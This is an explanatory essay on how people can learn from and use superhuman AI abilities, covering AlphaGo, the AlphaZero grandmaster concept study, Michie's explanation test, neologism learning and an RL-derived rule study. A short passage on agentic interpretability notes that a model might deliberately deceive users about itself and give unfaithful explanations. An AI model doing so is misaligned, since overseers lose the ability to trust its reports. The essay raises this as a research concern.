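# Making superhuman AI abilities usable by human decision-makers and institutions

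## What it takes to use an ability that no human has

In March 2016, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Demis Hassabis (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to use. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

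AI systems have since overtaken the best human experts at other tasks, and the people who might use those systems face the same difficulty as the commentators, with more at stake. A forecaster or military commander who receives advice better than their own judgement cannot rely on that judgement to tell it from bad advice. The advice can change their decision only if it disagrees with what they already think, and they then have to evaluate it using judgement that is worse than the AI's.

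People also can't judge whether to defer to an AI by how odd a move looks. Google estimated after the match that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game. AlphaGo responded badly to Lee's move, while estimating its own chance of winning at about 70 percent. A spectator who had learned from the second game to defer to AlphaGo would have been wrong to do so in the fourth.

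*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of machines that carry out research, reports a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people working alone, but significantly worse than whichever partner was better on its own. This shortfall occurred most often in tasks that called for a decision. When the AI was the stronger partner, human involvement frequently lowered the result. King lists several possible reasons. For instance, people may reject correct recommendations because they do not understand them, or accept wrong ones because the system seems authoritative.

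A superhuman ability is performance better than that of the best human experts in a given domain, even if it is limited to that domain. King considers AI systems superhuman at specific parts of science, such as searching vast quantities of information or tracking probabilities across many hypotheses, but still rates human scientists higher at tacit laboratory knowledge and at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. People or institutions absorb a superhuman ability when they can understand, contest and use it within their own way of making decisions.

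### Where the advantage comes from

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) set out to teach chess grandmasters ideas from the program AlphaZero. The paper lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: more computation, a new way of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people lack.

The source of an AI's ability limits what anyone can teach about it. Early chess engines used human chess knowledge, and their strength came from computing capacity, which let them consider orders of magnitude more variations than a person could. Knowing this does not help a person play better. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, wrote of a "human window" of comprehension, which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) traces to the brain's limits on computation and storage. An advantage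 that comes from examining millions of positions falls outside that window, so people can consult the engine but cannot acquire its ability.

New reasoning over known facts is a better prospect for teaching, since the learner already knows the facts and has to learn when to combine them. Missing knowledge is harder for both teacher and learner, because the learner needs a new concept and perhaps new words for it. Schut and colleagues group these two sources together as "super-human knowledge" and leave raw computation aside. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, free of irrelevant detail, that one party can pass to another to help them solve a task. For example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds.

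They picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. They say most research on interpreting AI has stayed in the overlap and tried to fit the machine's knowledge into human terms. They are looking for the knowledge that only the machine has, and they cite move 37 as a famous example. They may be right, but the move alone doesn't prove it, because AlphaGo relied on computation as well as learned knowledge. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves and then searched ahead through them.

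### Three grounds for acting on an output

People can rely on results they did not produce by understanding them, verifying them, or going by a track record. When a mechanic holds a worn brake pad next to a new one and explains the squeal, the car's owner agrees to the repair because she understands the fault, and she will recognise the noise next time. A customer collecting a copied key can verify it by trying it in the lock, without knowing how the locksmith cut it. A commuter who packs an umbrella because rain is forecast can neither follow how the forecast was made nor check it before leaving the house, so she relies on its track record, meaning its measured past performance.

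Understanding is the most demanding of these. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) defines it as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject that lets a person reason about it and revise their view. How much is enough depends on the person and the purpose. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without knowing the same things about it.

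Verification takes less work where a test exists, but it settles only narrow questions. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on why the United States should maintain its mathematicians, points out that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. A track record is evidence only about cases like those already counted. King would give the most weight to whichever person or system has been shown to be most reliable at the task, and none to a machine merely for doing well on unrelated benchmarks.

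The commentators in Seoul had little basis for judging AlphaGo's move 37. They did not understand it, they could check it only by watching the rest of the game, and AlphaGo's public record against professionals consisted of five wins over the European champion and one over Lee Sedol. Waiting is harmless in a game, but a commander or a hospital often has to act before finding out whether a recommendation is right.

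None of the three grounds guarantees contestability, meaning that the people who make a decision, or are affected by it, can in practice challenge an output and have it changed. A patient may have excellent statistical reasons to accept a machine's diagnosis but no way to dispute it. Park holds that in serious matters "the model said so" cannot end the discussion, and that someone must be able to find out what the system optimised, what evidence it left out and whether it answered the question at hand. King holds that a human reviewer needs adequate information, time, authority and competence, and that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process provides only an illusion of accountability.

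### Understanding the world and understanding the model

When people complain that nobody understands an AI system's prediction, they may mean that nobody understands the system, or that nobody understands the thing it predicts. It can be possible to understand one without the other. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher of science Sullivan (2022) discusses a medical model that forecasts conditions as different as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than its competitors but is harder to interpret. Before turning to Sullivan's reply, *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out the usual worry that scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model only if they understand the model.

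Sullivan disagrees, arguing that the main obstacle is uncertainty about the link between the model and the phenomenon. Suppose a network identifies a group of patients as likely to develop diabetes, and separate clinical studies then confirm a common cause. Doctors have learned something about diabetes without tracing any of the network's calculations. Now suppose the network had instead picked up on which clinics order the most tests. A complete account of its workings would expose the error but teach the doctors nothing about the disease.

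Some philosophers reply that this holds only for a weak notion of understanding, and that the network's opacity does hinder anyone who wants to explain why something happens. The disagreement is partly about how much "understanding" should require. In practice, the answer depends partly on the stakes. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that where a wrong conclusion would do more harm, scientists need both stronger outside validation of the model and more transparency within it.

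An AI system's explanation of its own output is faithful if it reports what produced that output. Language models can also write persuasive explanations that have little to do with how they reached their conclusions, and a reader cannot tell the two kinds apart by how well they are written.

### Michie's test

In 1988, Michie proposed judging explanations by their effect on the person who receives them, and he sorted learning systems into three grades. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols that a person can read. An ultra-strong learner teaches its hypothesis to a person, whose performance then improves. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), that person must outperform someone who has studied only the training data. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement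 learning, places AlphaGo in the weak grade despite its strength at Go.

"Explainable" is otherwise a label that developers can award to their own systems. Michie's criterion makes it something an experimenter can find to be false. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the test as a subtraction:

$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h$$

The experimenter draws two random groups from the same population. One briefly studies a set of worked examples, and the other studies what the machine produced from those examples. Both groups then work on new cases without their materials. The first group's mean score is $\tau_h$ and the second's is $\tau_{ex}$. If $\tau_{ex}$ is higher than $\tau_h$ and the difference is statistically significant, people learned something from the machine's output that they did not get from the examples.

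A correct explanation can also leave people worse off than no explanation if it is too much to take in. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) tested rules that a machine had learned for simple two-person games. Learners did significantly better than people who taught themselves when the rules fitted within their cognitive limits, and significantly worse when the rules exceeded them.

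The 2025 trial concerned a more general skill, choosing which test to run next when looking for a fault. The best test is the one that splits the remaining suspects most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that divides them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that singles out one of the eight yields only about 0.54 on average. Participants learned on electrical circuits and then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. Some taught themselves, some were given explanations that language models wrote from machine-learned rules, and some were given short explanations by human experts. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations used in the trial, rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates of earlier studies, but participants who were given them did no better than those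 who taught themselves. The experts' short explanations helped only people who had started out stronger.

These results are exploratory, and the language models that wrote the explanations are well behind those of late 2026. Still, high marks from an AI judge did not predict whether people learned from an explanation, and only a trial with people would show whether they do. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, suggests that superhuman systems are now easier to learn from because models can explain their moves in English. That may be true, but these results count against assuming it without such a trial.

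King revives Michie's criterion for "AI scientists", machines that form hypotheses, run experiments to test them and revise their beliefs. The test is whether scientists taught by the machine can then make predictions, design experiments or solve problems that were beyond them before. For King, the strong evidence would be a controlled study of human performance. In a small-scale precedent from 2018, Muggleton and colleagues found that people could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples but could apply a definition of it produced by a logic-based learning program. King also requires explanations to be faithful, which Michie's subtraction does not measure, because a simplified explanation may raise people's scores while misrepresenting how the machine reached its result.

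### Why understand a machine that needs no correcting

A person who does very well on Michie's test may still perform far worse than the machine that taught them. For cases where the machine's results are also more reliable without human intervention, Zhu and colleagues distinguish four purposes that human understanding can still serve.

| Purpose | What understanding does | Example |
|---|---|---|
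| Reflective agency | Helps people work out what they want | Someone compares possible careers and changes their goals |
| Effective action | Helps people reach a goal they have already accepted, and find and fix faults | An engineer sees why an AI-written program fails and repairs it |
| Collective governance | Shows who decides, how they handle trade-offs and who answers for the result | Community representatives learn who gains from a public investment and who bears the risk |
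| Epistemic value | Has worth for its own sake | A person studies a machine-made proof out of curiosity |

Only effective action depends on people improving the machine's result. The other three would remain even if the result needed no improvement, because they require the people concerned to understand for themselves. A machine may compare careers very well, but a person who never grasps the alternatives has not reconsidered their goals. A correct ranking of public investments does not give the people who must live with it a say in the trade-offs. A discovery stored in a database does not satisfy anyone's curiosity until they understand it.

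Zhu and colleagues are arguing about what is worth having, and do not claim to have measured anyone's understanding. They illustrate the argument with two invented cases, an AI-discovered energy technology and a public investment decision. They accept that understanding takes time and money, that nobody needs to understand everything, and that delegation is sometimes the right choice. They also do not assume that people will keep authority over every AI activity. So although their argument bears on handover, the practice of leaving a class of decisions to AI systems that no human can in practice overrule, it does not rule handover out.

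It is also a strong assumption that correction is no longer necessary. King describes a paradox of automation in which people practise the relevant skills less as systems become more capable, although human intervention may matter most when a system encounters something unusual or dangerous. An organisation that stops teaching these skills because its system has a good record may be late to discover that it still needs them.

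Any attempt to put a superhuman ability to human use raises four questions. Did the machine give people a concept, a rule, a checked answer, or only a recommendation? How did anyone test whether people could use it, and what did they compare the results with? Who could object, and did they have the time and authority to change the outcome? What was lost in making the ability usable? The last question is the easiest to forget, because a rule simple enough to teach may leave out what made the machine better, and the people who learned the rule may have no way to notice.

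## Teaching grandmasters chess ideas found inside AlphaZero

Chess players already learn from engines by asking them to assess positions or by studying their games for patterns, but they tend to notice patterns that resemble ideas they already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to avoid that bias in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023). AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without using human games. The researchers searched its neural network for ideas without deciding in advance what to look for. They then showed four grandmasters examples of these ideas and tested whether the grandmasters could solve new positions of the same kind.

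### What only the machine knows

The study represents human knowledge (H) and AlphaZero's knowledge (M) as two overlapping sets. M∩H is the knowledge they share, H−M is what only humans have, and M−H is what only AlphaZero has.

AlphaZero's chess concepts overlap heavily with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the network, which had learned them without seeing a human game. Grandmasters already know these shared concepts, so they would gain little from being taught them.

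Schut and colleagues looked for signs of M−H by passing positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers counted how many independent directions these lists spanned, as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions themselves spanned nearly the same number of directions (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans), so greater variety on the board does not seem to explain the gap.

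These differences are only about 5 and 3.5 percent, and a direction is not the same as an idea. The differences gave the researchers a reason to search those two layers, but they don't prove that either layer contains anything new to people.

Another chess network becomes harder to describe in human terms in its later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a model with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. Those layers must rely partly on something other than the familiar concepts, although it may not be anything a person could learn.

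### How the search for a concept works

Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines its network with a search. From the current position, it builds a tree of possible moves and replies and comes to prefer one branch, which is in effect a plan several moves long. The tree also contains branches it rated lower or visited less. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred plan has some purpose, such as making the pieces more active. If so, the network's activations should reflect that purpose more strongly along the preferred branch than along a worse one.

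They represent a concept as a vector, which is a list of weights with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find the weights, they solve this problem:

$$\min \lVert v_{c,l} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v_{c,l}^{\top} z^{+}_{t,l} \;\ge\; v_{c,l}^{\top} z^{-}_{t,l} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

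The letter $c$ stands for the concept, $l$ for the layer, and $v_{c,l}$ for the vector of weights. The activations at step $t$ are $z^{+}_{t,l}$ on the preferred branch and $z^{-}_{t,l}$ on the worse one, and $T$ is the number of steps. The symbol $\top$ marks the multiply-and-add operation that produces the score. The condition on the right requires the preferred branch to score at least as high as the worse one at every step. The expression on the left, $\lVert v_{c,l} \rVert_1$, is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. Minimizing this sum pushes most of the weights to zero, leaving a sparse vector that relies on few activations.

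Suppose a layer had only three activations and the branches only two steps. At the first step, the preferred branch exceeds the worse one by 2, 1 and −1. At the second, it exceeds it by 2, −2 and 3. If the preferred branch has to win by at least one point each time, the cheapest solution puts a weight of 0.5 on the first activation and nothing on the others. (Some such margin is necessary in practice, because a vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written.)

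Many vectors fit a single comparison, so the researchers also compare the preferred line with worse branches that split off at later moves. Each added branch imposes more conditions and makes a coincidental match less likely. They ignore pairs of branches that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

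Once they have a vector, they look for other positions in which the preferred branch beats a worse one on the same score throughout. They call these positions prototypes and use them as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but AlphaZero finds no other plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

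The method can find only concepts that the network encodes as a single direction. It also looks for one concept behind each plan, even though a plan may combine several.

### Filtering out the unteachable and the familiar

Many of the vectors either represent ideas people already know or apply only to the position they came from. Schut and colleagues removed these in two stages.

The researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of a concept's test positions. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some of the concept's prototypes, then measured how often it agreed with AlphaZero on prototypes it had not seen. For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples shown, the student learned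 faster from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level on the concept that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

The student trained on prototypes improved more than the student trained on random positions, even when both were tested on random positions. Training on prototypes apparently improved general chess skill, so some of a student's progress on a concept's puzzles may not come from learning that concept.

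The novelty filter asks whether AlphaZero's games provide better building blocks for a vector than human games do. The researchers extract a set of basic directions from each collection of games and try to rebuild the concept vector from $k$ of them at a time:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v_{c,l}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u^{h}_{i}\Big\rVert^{2}\;-\;\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v_{c,l}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u^{a}_{i}\Big\rVert^{2}$$

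Here $u^{h}_i$ are the directions from human games, $u^{a}_i$ are those from AlphaZero's games, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are their respective weights. Each half of the formula is the smallest error possible when approximating the concept with $k$ directions from one set. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions gave the closer approximation. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

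The researchers had already favoured ideas that AlphaZero developed late, by looking for ideas in positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent of the points against the weaker.

Neither step can establish that an idea is new to people. The novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with games that grandmasters played, but a player may know an idea and rarely get the chance to use it, or may distrust it. The comparison also represents both sets of games using AlphaZero's own activations. The grandmasters' reactions are therefore important evidence about novelty as well as learning.

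### What the grandmasters learned

The four participants all held or had held world championship titles and ranked in the top 0.004 percent of internationally rated players. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts.

In the first phase, the grandmasters tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried four new puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to. The paper's total of 36 to 48 puzzles per person fits this design only if it includes the second-phase repeats, so each grandmaster saw roughly 24 to 32 different positions.

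| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15, as printed | 6 |

The last row is inconsistent. Seven out of 15 is 47 percent, a gain of 9 points, but the reported gain of 6 points fits seven out of 16, or 44 percent. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before.

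One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned involves quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move leaves Black's king more vulnerable. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6, but in a losing position if it isn't.

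Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a modest queen move, Qd2. In one continuation, White sacrifices a pawn on b4, near its own king, to gain space and open the position. This goes against the usual advice to keep the king safe and hold on to material. The grandmaster had missed the idea in both puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's lines, they called Qd2 "useful" but the plan behind it "not natural". They solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

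The grandmasters did not improve after the lesson on five of the 13 concepts. Their scores stayed the same on three and fell on two. All five concepts had passed the teachability filter, so four worked puzzles may not be enough to teach a world champion a concept that a network can learn from examples. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles may have been harder than others, that some concepts may be harder to teach, and that the players may have overthought. With only four puzzles before the lesson and four after, one unusually difficult position could turn a gain into a loss.

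### How far the scores can be trusted

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 puzzles before the lessons and 24 afterwards, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small to be consistent with the published counts. If scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and rose by 11 puzzles in total, the standard error must be at least 0.32, which puts the average gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still some evidence of improvement, but it is far weaker than the paper's figure suggests, and the calculation treats concepts taught to the same person as independent.

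The study also has no comparison group, which Michie's test requires. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may look for surprising moves in the next dozen positions, and find more of them without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that grandmasters look for unobvious ideas anyway and should be less affected by this than weaker players. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it.

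When the researchers trained the student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games, it also improved, though by less than it did after training on the concepts. They could have made the same comparison with people by having some grandmasters study random positions, with solutions, before trying the concept puzzles. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the grandmasters' 11-puzzle gain came from the concepts.

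The study counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable because AlphaZero is so much stronger than the grandmasters, but some positions may have another good move, which would be counted as wrong. The grandmasters could not play their own choice against AlphaZero to see how it would respond. Schut and colleagues propose allowing this in future work, so that players can find out why their own approach fails. Players could also use it to challenge AlphaZero's answer, and learn from the result whichever side was right.

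No one came away with a statement of what they had learned, either. The researchers wrote descriptions of the concepts but admit that these may not fully capture them. They also mapped one discovered concept onto known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links help relate the concept to familiar ideas, but they don't explain what its examples have in common. A grandmaster who had learned such a concept could give a student the puzzles but would struggle to explain what to look for.

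Schut and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study, which seems right. The grandmasters' comments are reasonable evidence that AlphaZero's network contains plans that seem new to the best players, and the scores suggest that the players can learn some of them from examples. The puzzles are public, so other groups can use them, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are confidential.

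### A machine that models its pupil

The grandmasters all received the same kind of lesson, whatever they already knew. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more personal approach, in which a language model takes the initiative in a conversation to help someone understand it. The model tracks what the person knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations to them, while the person learns how the model works. King similarly thinks AI scientists should take account of what their human pupils already know.

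Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then design puzzles that lead the player step by step towards a superhuman concept, answering questions along the way. This would fill an obvious gap in the grandmaster study, but the paper does not test it.

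The proposal depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say conversation may be the wrong tool if a model deliberately and successfully deceives its user, since the model could leave out the behaviour that matters most. For high-stakes safety work they prefer methods that inspect a model's internals directly, though they think conversation might be useful alongside them. Researchers could question a model while altering parts of its network, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery, and look for contradictions between its explanations and what the alterations reveal.

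A cooperative model can mislead people as well. Kim and colleagues point out that models often have little insight into why they behave as they do. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a model may give unfaithful explanations and also make errors when describing its own limitations. It also objects that the explanation a user gets depends on the questions they ask, which makes conversations hard to compare. A chess player can manage these problems because a bad lesson will show up in their results, but someone who wants to know whether a model is safe has no such check on what it says about itself.

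Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success by whether a person can predict how a machine concept applies to new cases, or by whether a chess player's rating goes up. Because human trials are slow and expensive, they would also use language models as stand-ins for human learners during development. In the trial by Ai and colleagues, however, explanations that AI judges scored highly gave people no advantage. Judging an explanation is a different task from simulating a learner, but the result is still a reason to test stand-ins against real learners before relying on them.

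### New words for machine concepts

Describing an unfamiliar idea in existing words tends to make it sound like one people already have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) therefore propose inventing words for the concepts that machines use. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. If a network has something resembling "sentiment", for example, giving it a new name reminds researchers that it may differ from the human notion. A good word would be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative, as "fork" and "pin" are for chess players.

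Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept at enough length, but they compare relying on long descriptions to having to explain what a house is whenever the subject comes up. The chess study gives them some support, since several paragraphs of description left it unclear what united the examples of one concept. A name alone would not have made this clear, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

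Its method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The training uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Because nothing else in the model changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In one experiment, the researchers created a word for answers that Gemma, a Google language model, would itself rate as good. Gemma wrote and rated several answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on its highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they then asked for answers that were "extremely good" in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not good". Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave an effusive one in the first case and refused on safety grounds in the second. This shows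 that Gemma rates refusals lower, though the difference in ratings is modest and the finding is not superhuman knowledge.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the technique more thoroughly. They trained new words for seven simple properties, including brevity, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92 percent of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, although the word for long answers closed only 36 percent.

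They then asked the model what its new words meant. To test each description, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether the behaviour changed in the same way. Descriptions compiled from a longer questionnaire closed 83 percent of the gap on average, compared with 25 percent for the model's first one-word synonym. So a model can often produce a usable description of a word it has learned only from examples.

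Some of those descriptions work only for machines. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief". So a description can pass this test by changing a model's behaviour and still teach a person nothing, or something false.

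People had chosen most of these properties and could already name them. The new word closest to a machine concept described answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a quality with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word and 28 percent of the time when given only a few examples. The experiment had no human learners, so it is unknown whether people could also learn to recognise this quality.

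*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) later tested whether language models can put transferable chess ideas into words. It scored explanations of moves by how well their ideas carried over to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly poorly, and often described surface features of the board. This weakens the case for optimism in *AI Finds A Way* about models that can justify their actions in English, at least when someone simply asks for an explanation.

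Press and Golubev then gave the same models a procedure called BinProp, which needs no further training. It explains why one move is better than another by looking for properties that appear in the continuation of only one of them. Schut and colleagues compared good and bad lines in a similar way, but BinProp produces its explanation in plain language. It nearly tripled the models' average score, and it also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without adjustment. The score is computed automatically and measures whether an idea applies to other positions. Players would still need to be tested on whether they find better moves on their own after studying the explanations.

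## Turning a machine's strategy into one rule a worker can follow

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to work out for themselves what each set of puzzles had in common. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) tested a much shorter lesson, a single written rule. Their algorithm compares how people do a job with the best strategy a computer can find, then picks the rule that would help most if people followed it.

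Some valuable workplace knowledge already fits in one sentence. For example, experienced physicians order laboratory tests early in a visit, which avoids delays. A doctor may take years to discover this rule because many other decisions, as well as crowding in the hospital, also affect how long a patient waits.

### A kitchen with four burgers to make

The experiment used a computer game in which the player manages a kitchen and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Someone has to chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. The three virtual workers take different numbers of steps over each task:

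| Worker | Chop | Cook | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players learn how long a worker takes on a task only by assigning it. They often have to choose between giving an idle worker an unsuitable job and leaving that worker idle until a better job comes up. For example, if the server, who plates fastest, starts cooking, she can't plate for the next 12 steps. The harm from a bad assignment may appear much later, and players can't tell from the final total which assignment caused it.

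With all three workers, the best strategy takes 20 steps and the server never cooks. In a harder version, the chef leaves and the best strategy takes 34 steps. The server now has to cook two of the four burgers, despite being the slowest cook. The published task times alone would allow the sous-chef and server to finish in 27 steps with the server cooking only once, so the game must have involved some further delay or restriction.

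### How the algorithm chooses a rule

The researchers first trained a small neural network to play the game well. What it learned is a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. They then recorded 355 people playing without advice, and scored candidate rules of the form "if this is the situation, take this action" against those records:

$$G(r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\sum_{t\in A_j(r)}\Big[Q^{*}\big(s_{jt},\,r(s_{jt})\big)-Q^{*}\big(s_{jt},\,b_{jt}\big)\Big]$$

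$G(r)$ is the estimated number of steps that a candidate rule $r$ would save per round, $n$ is the number of recorded rounds, and $A_j(r)$ is the set of steps in round $j$ at which the rule applies. At step $t$ of that round, the player took action $b_{jt}$ in situation $s_{jt}$, and $r(s_{jt})$ is the action the rule prescribes in that situation. $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then playing perfectly. Each step subtracts one point, so a value of −10 means the round will last ten more steps. The algorithm picks the rule with the largest $G(r)$.

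Suppose the records cover 100 rounds and there are two candidate rules. The first corrects a mistake that players made once in each of 80 rounds, raising the Q-value from −11 to −10 each time. The second corrects a mistake that players made once in each of only 20 rounds, but it raises the Q-value from −16 to −10. The first rule would save 80 steps, or 0.8 per round, and the second would save 120, or 1.2 per round. The algorithm therefore chooses the second rule, whereas a method based on the most common mistake would choose the first.

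This calculation assumes that every player follows the rule they are taught. If 90 percent followed the first rule and only half followed the second, the first would save 0.72 steps per round and the second 0.6, so the first would be the better one to teach. Bastani and colleagues left willingness to follow a rule out of the score because it is hard to predict before people have seen the rule.

They also assumed that following a rule would barely change which situations players face later, and say that the data support this. But they say one of their comparison rules failed because people who apply a rule end up in unfamiliar situations and have to learn to handle them. The Q-values don't include that difficulty, because they are calculated as if play were perfect after the rule's action.

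The first rules the algorithm produced were too specific for people to use, since each covered one worker, one task and one burger. The researchers merged them into instructions such as "Server should cook twice". They also removed rules that rarely applied or that contradicted the expert policy more than half the time.

### What the rules did for players

In the main experiments, 1,317 people played three rounds with a full staff, and another 1,011 played two rounds with a full staff followed by four without the chef. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The first received no rule for the kitchen under test, and the second received the algorithm's rule. The third received a rule from a simpler method that imitates the best policy by finding where people most often depart from it. The fourth received the rule that earlier players had voted most useful, from a list that included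 the algorithm's choice.

The final-round averages below are in steps and come from Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

| Source of rule | Rule with a full staff | Steps | Rule without the chef | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.86 | – | 37.82 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
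| Imitation | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |

With a full staff, 35 percent of those given the algorithm's rule played the final round perfectly, compared with 24 to 29 percent in the other groups. Without the chef, 19 percent of those given the rule, which was one short sentence, played it perfectly, compared with less than 1 percent in every other group. Few people seem able to discover the strategy for working without the chef on their own in four rounds.

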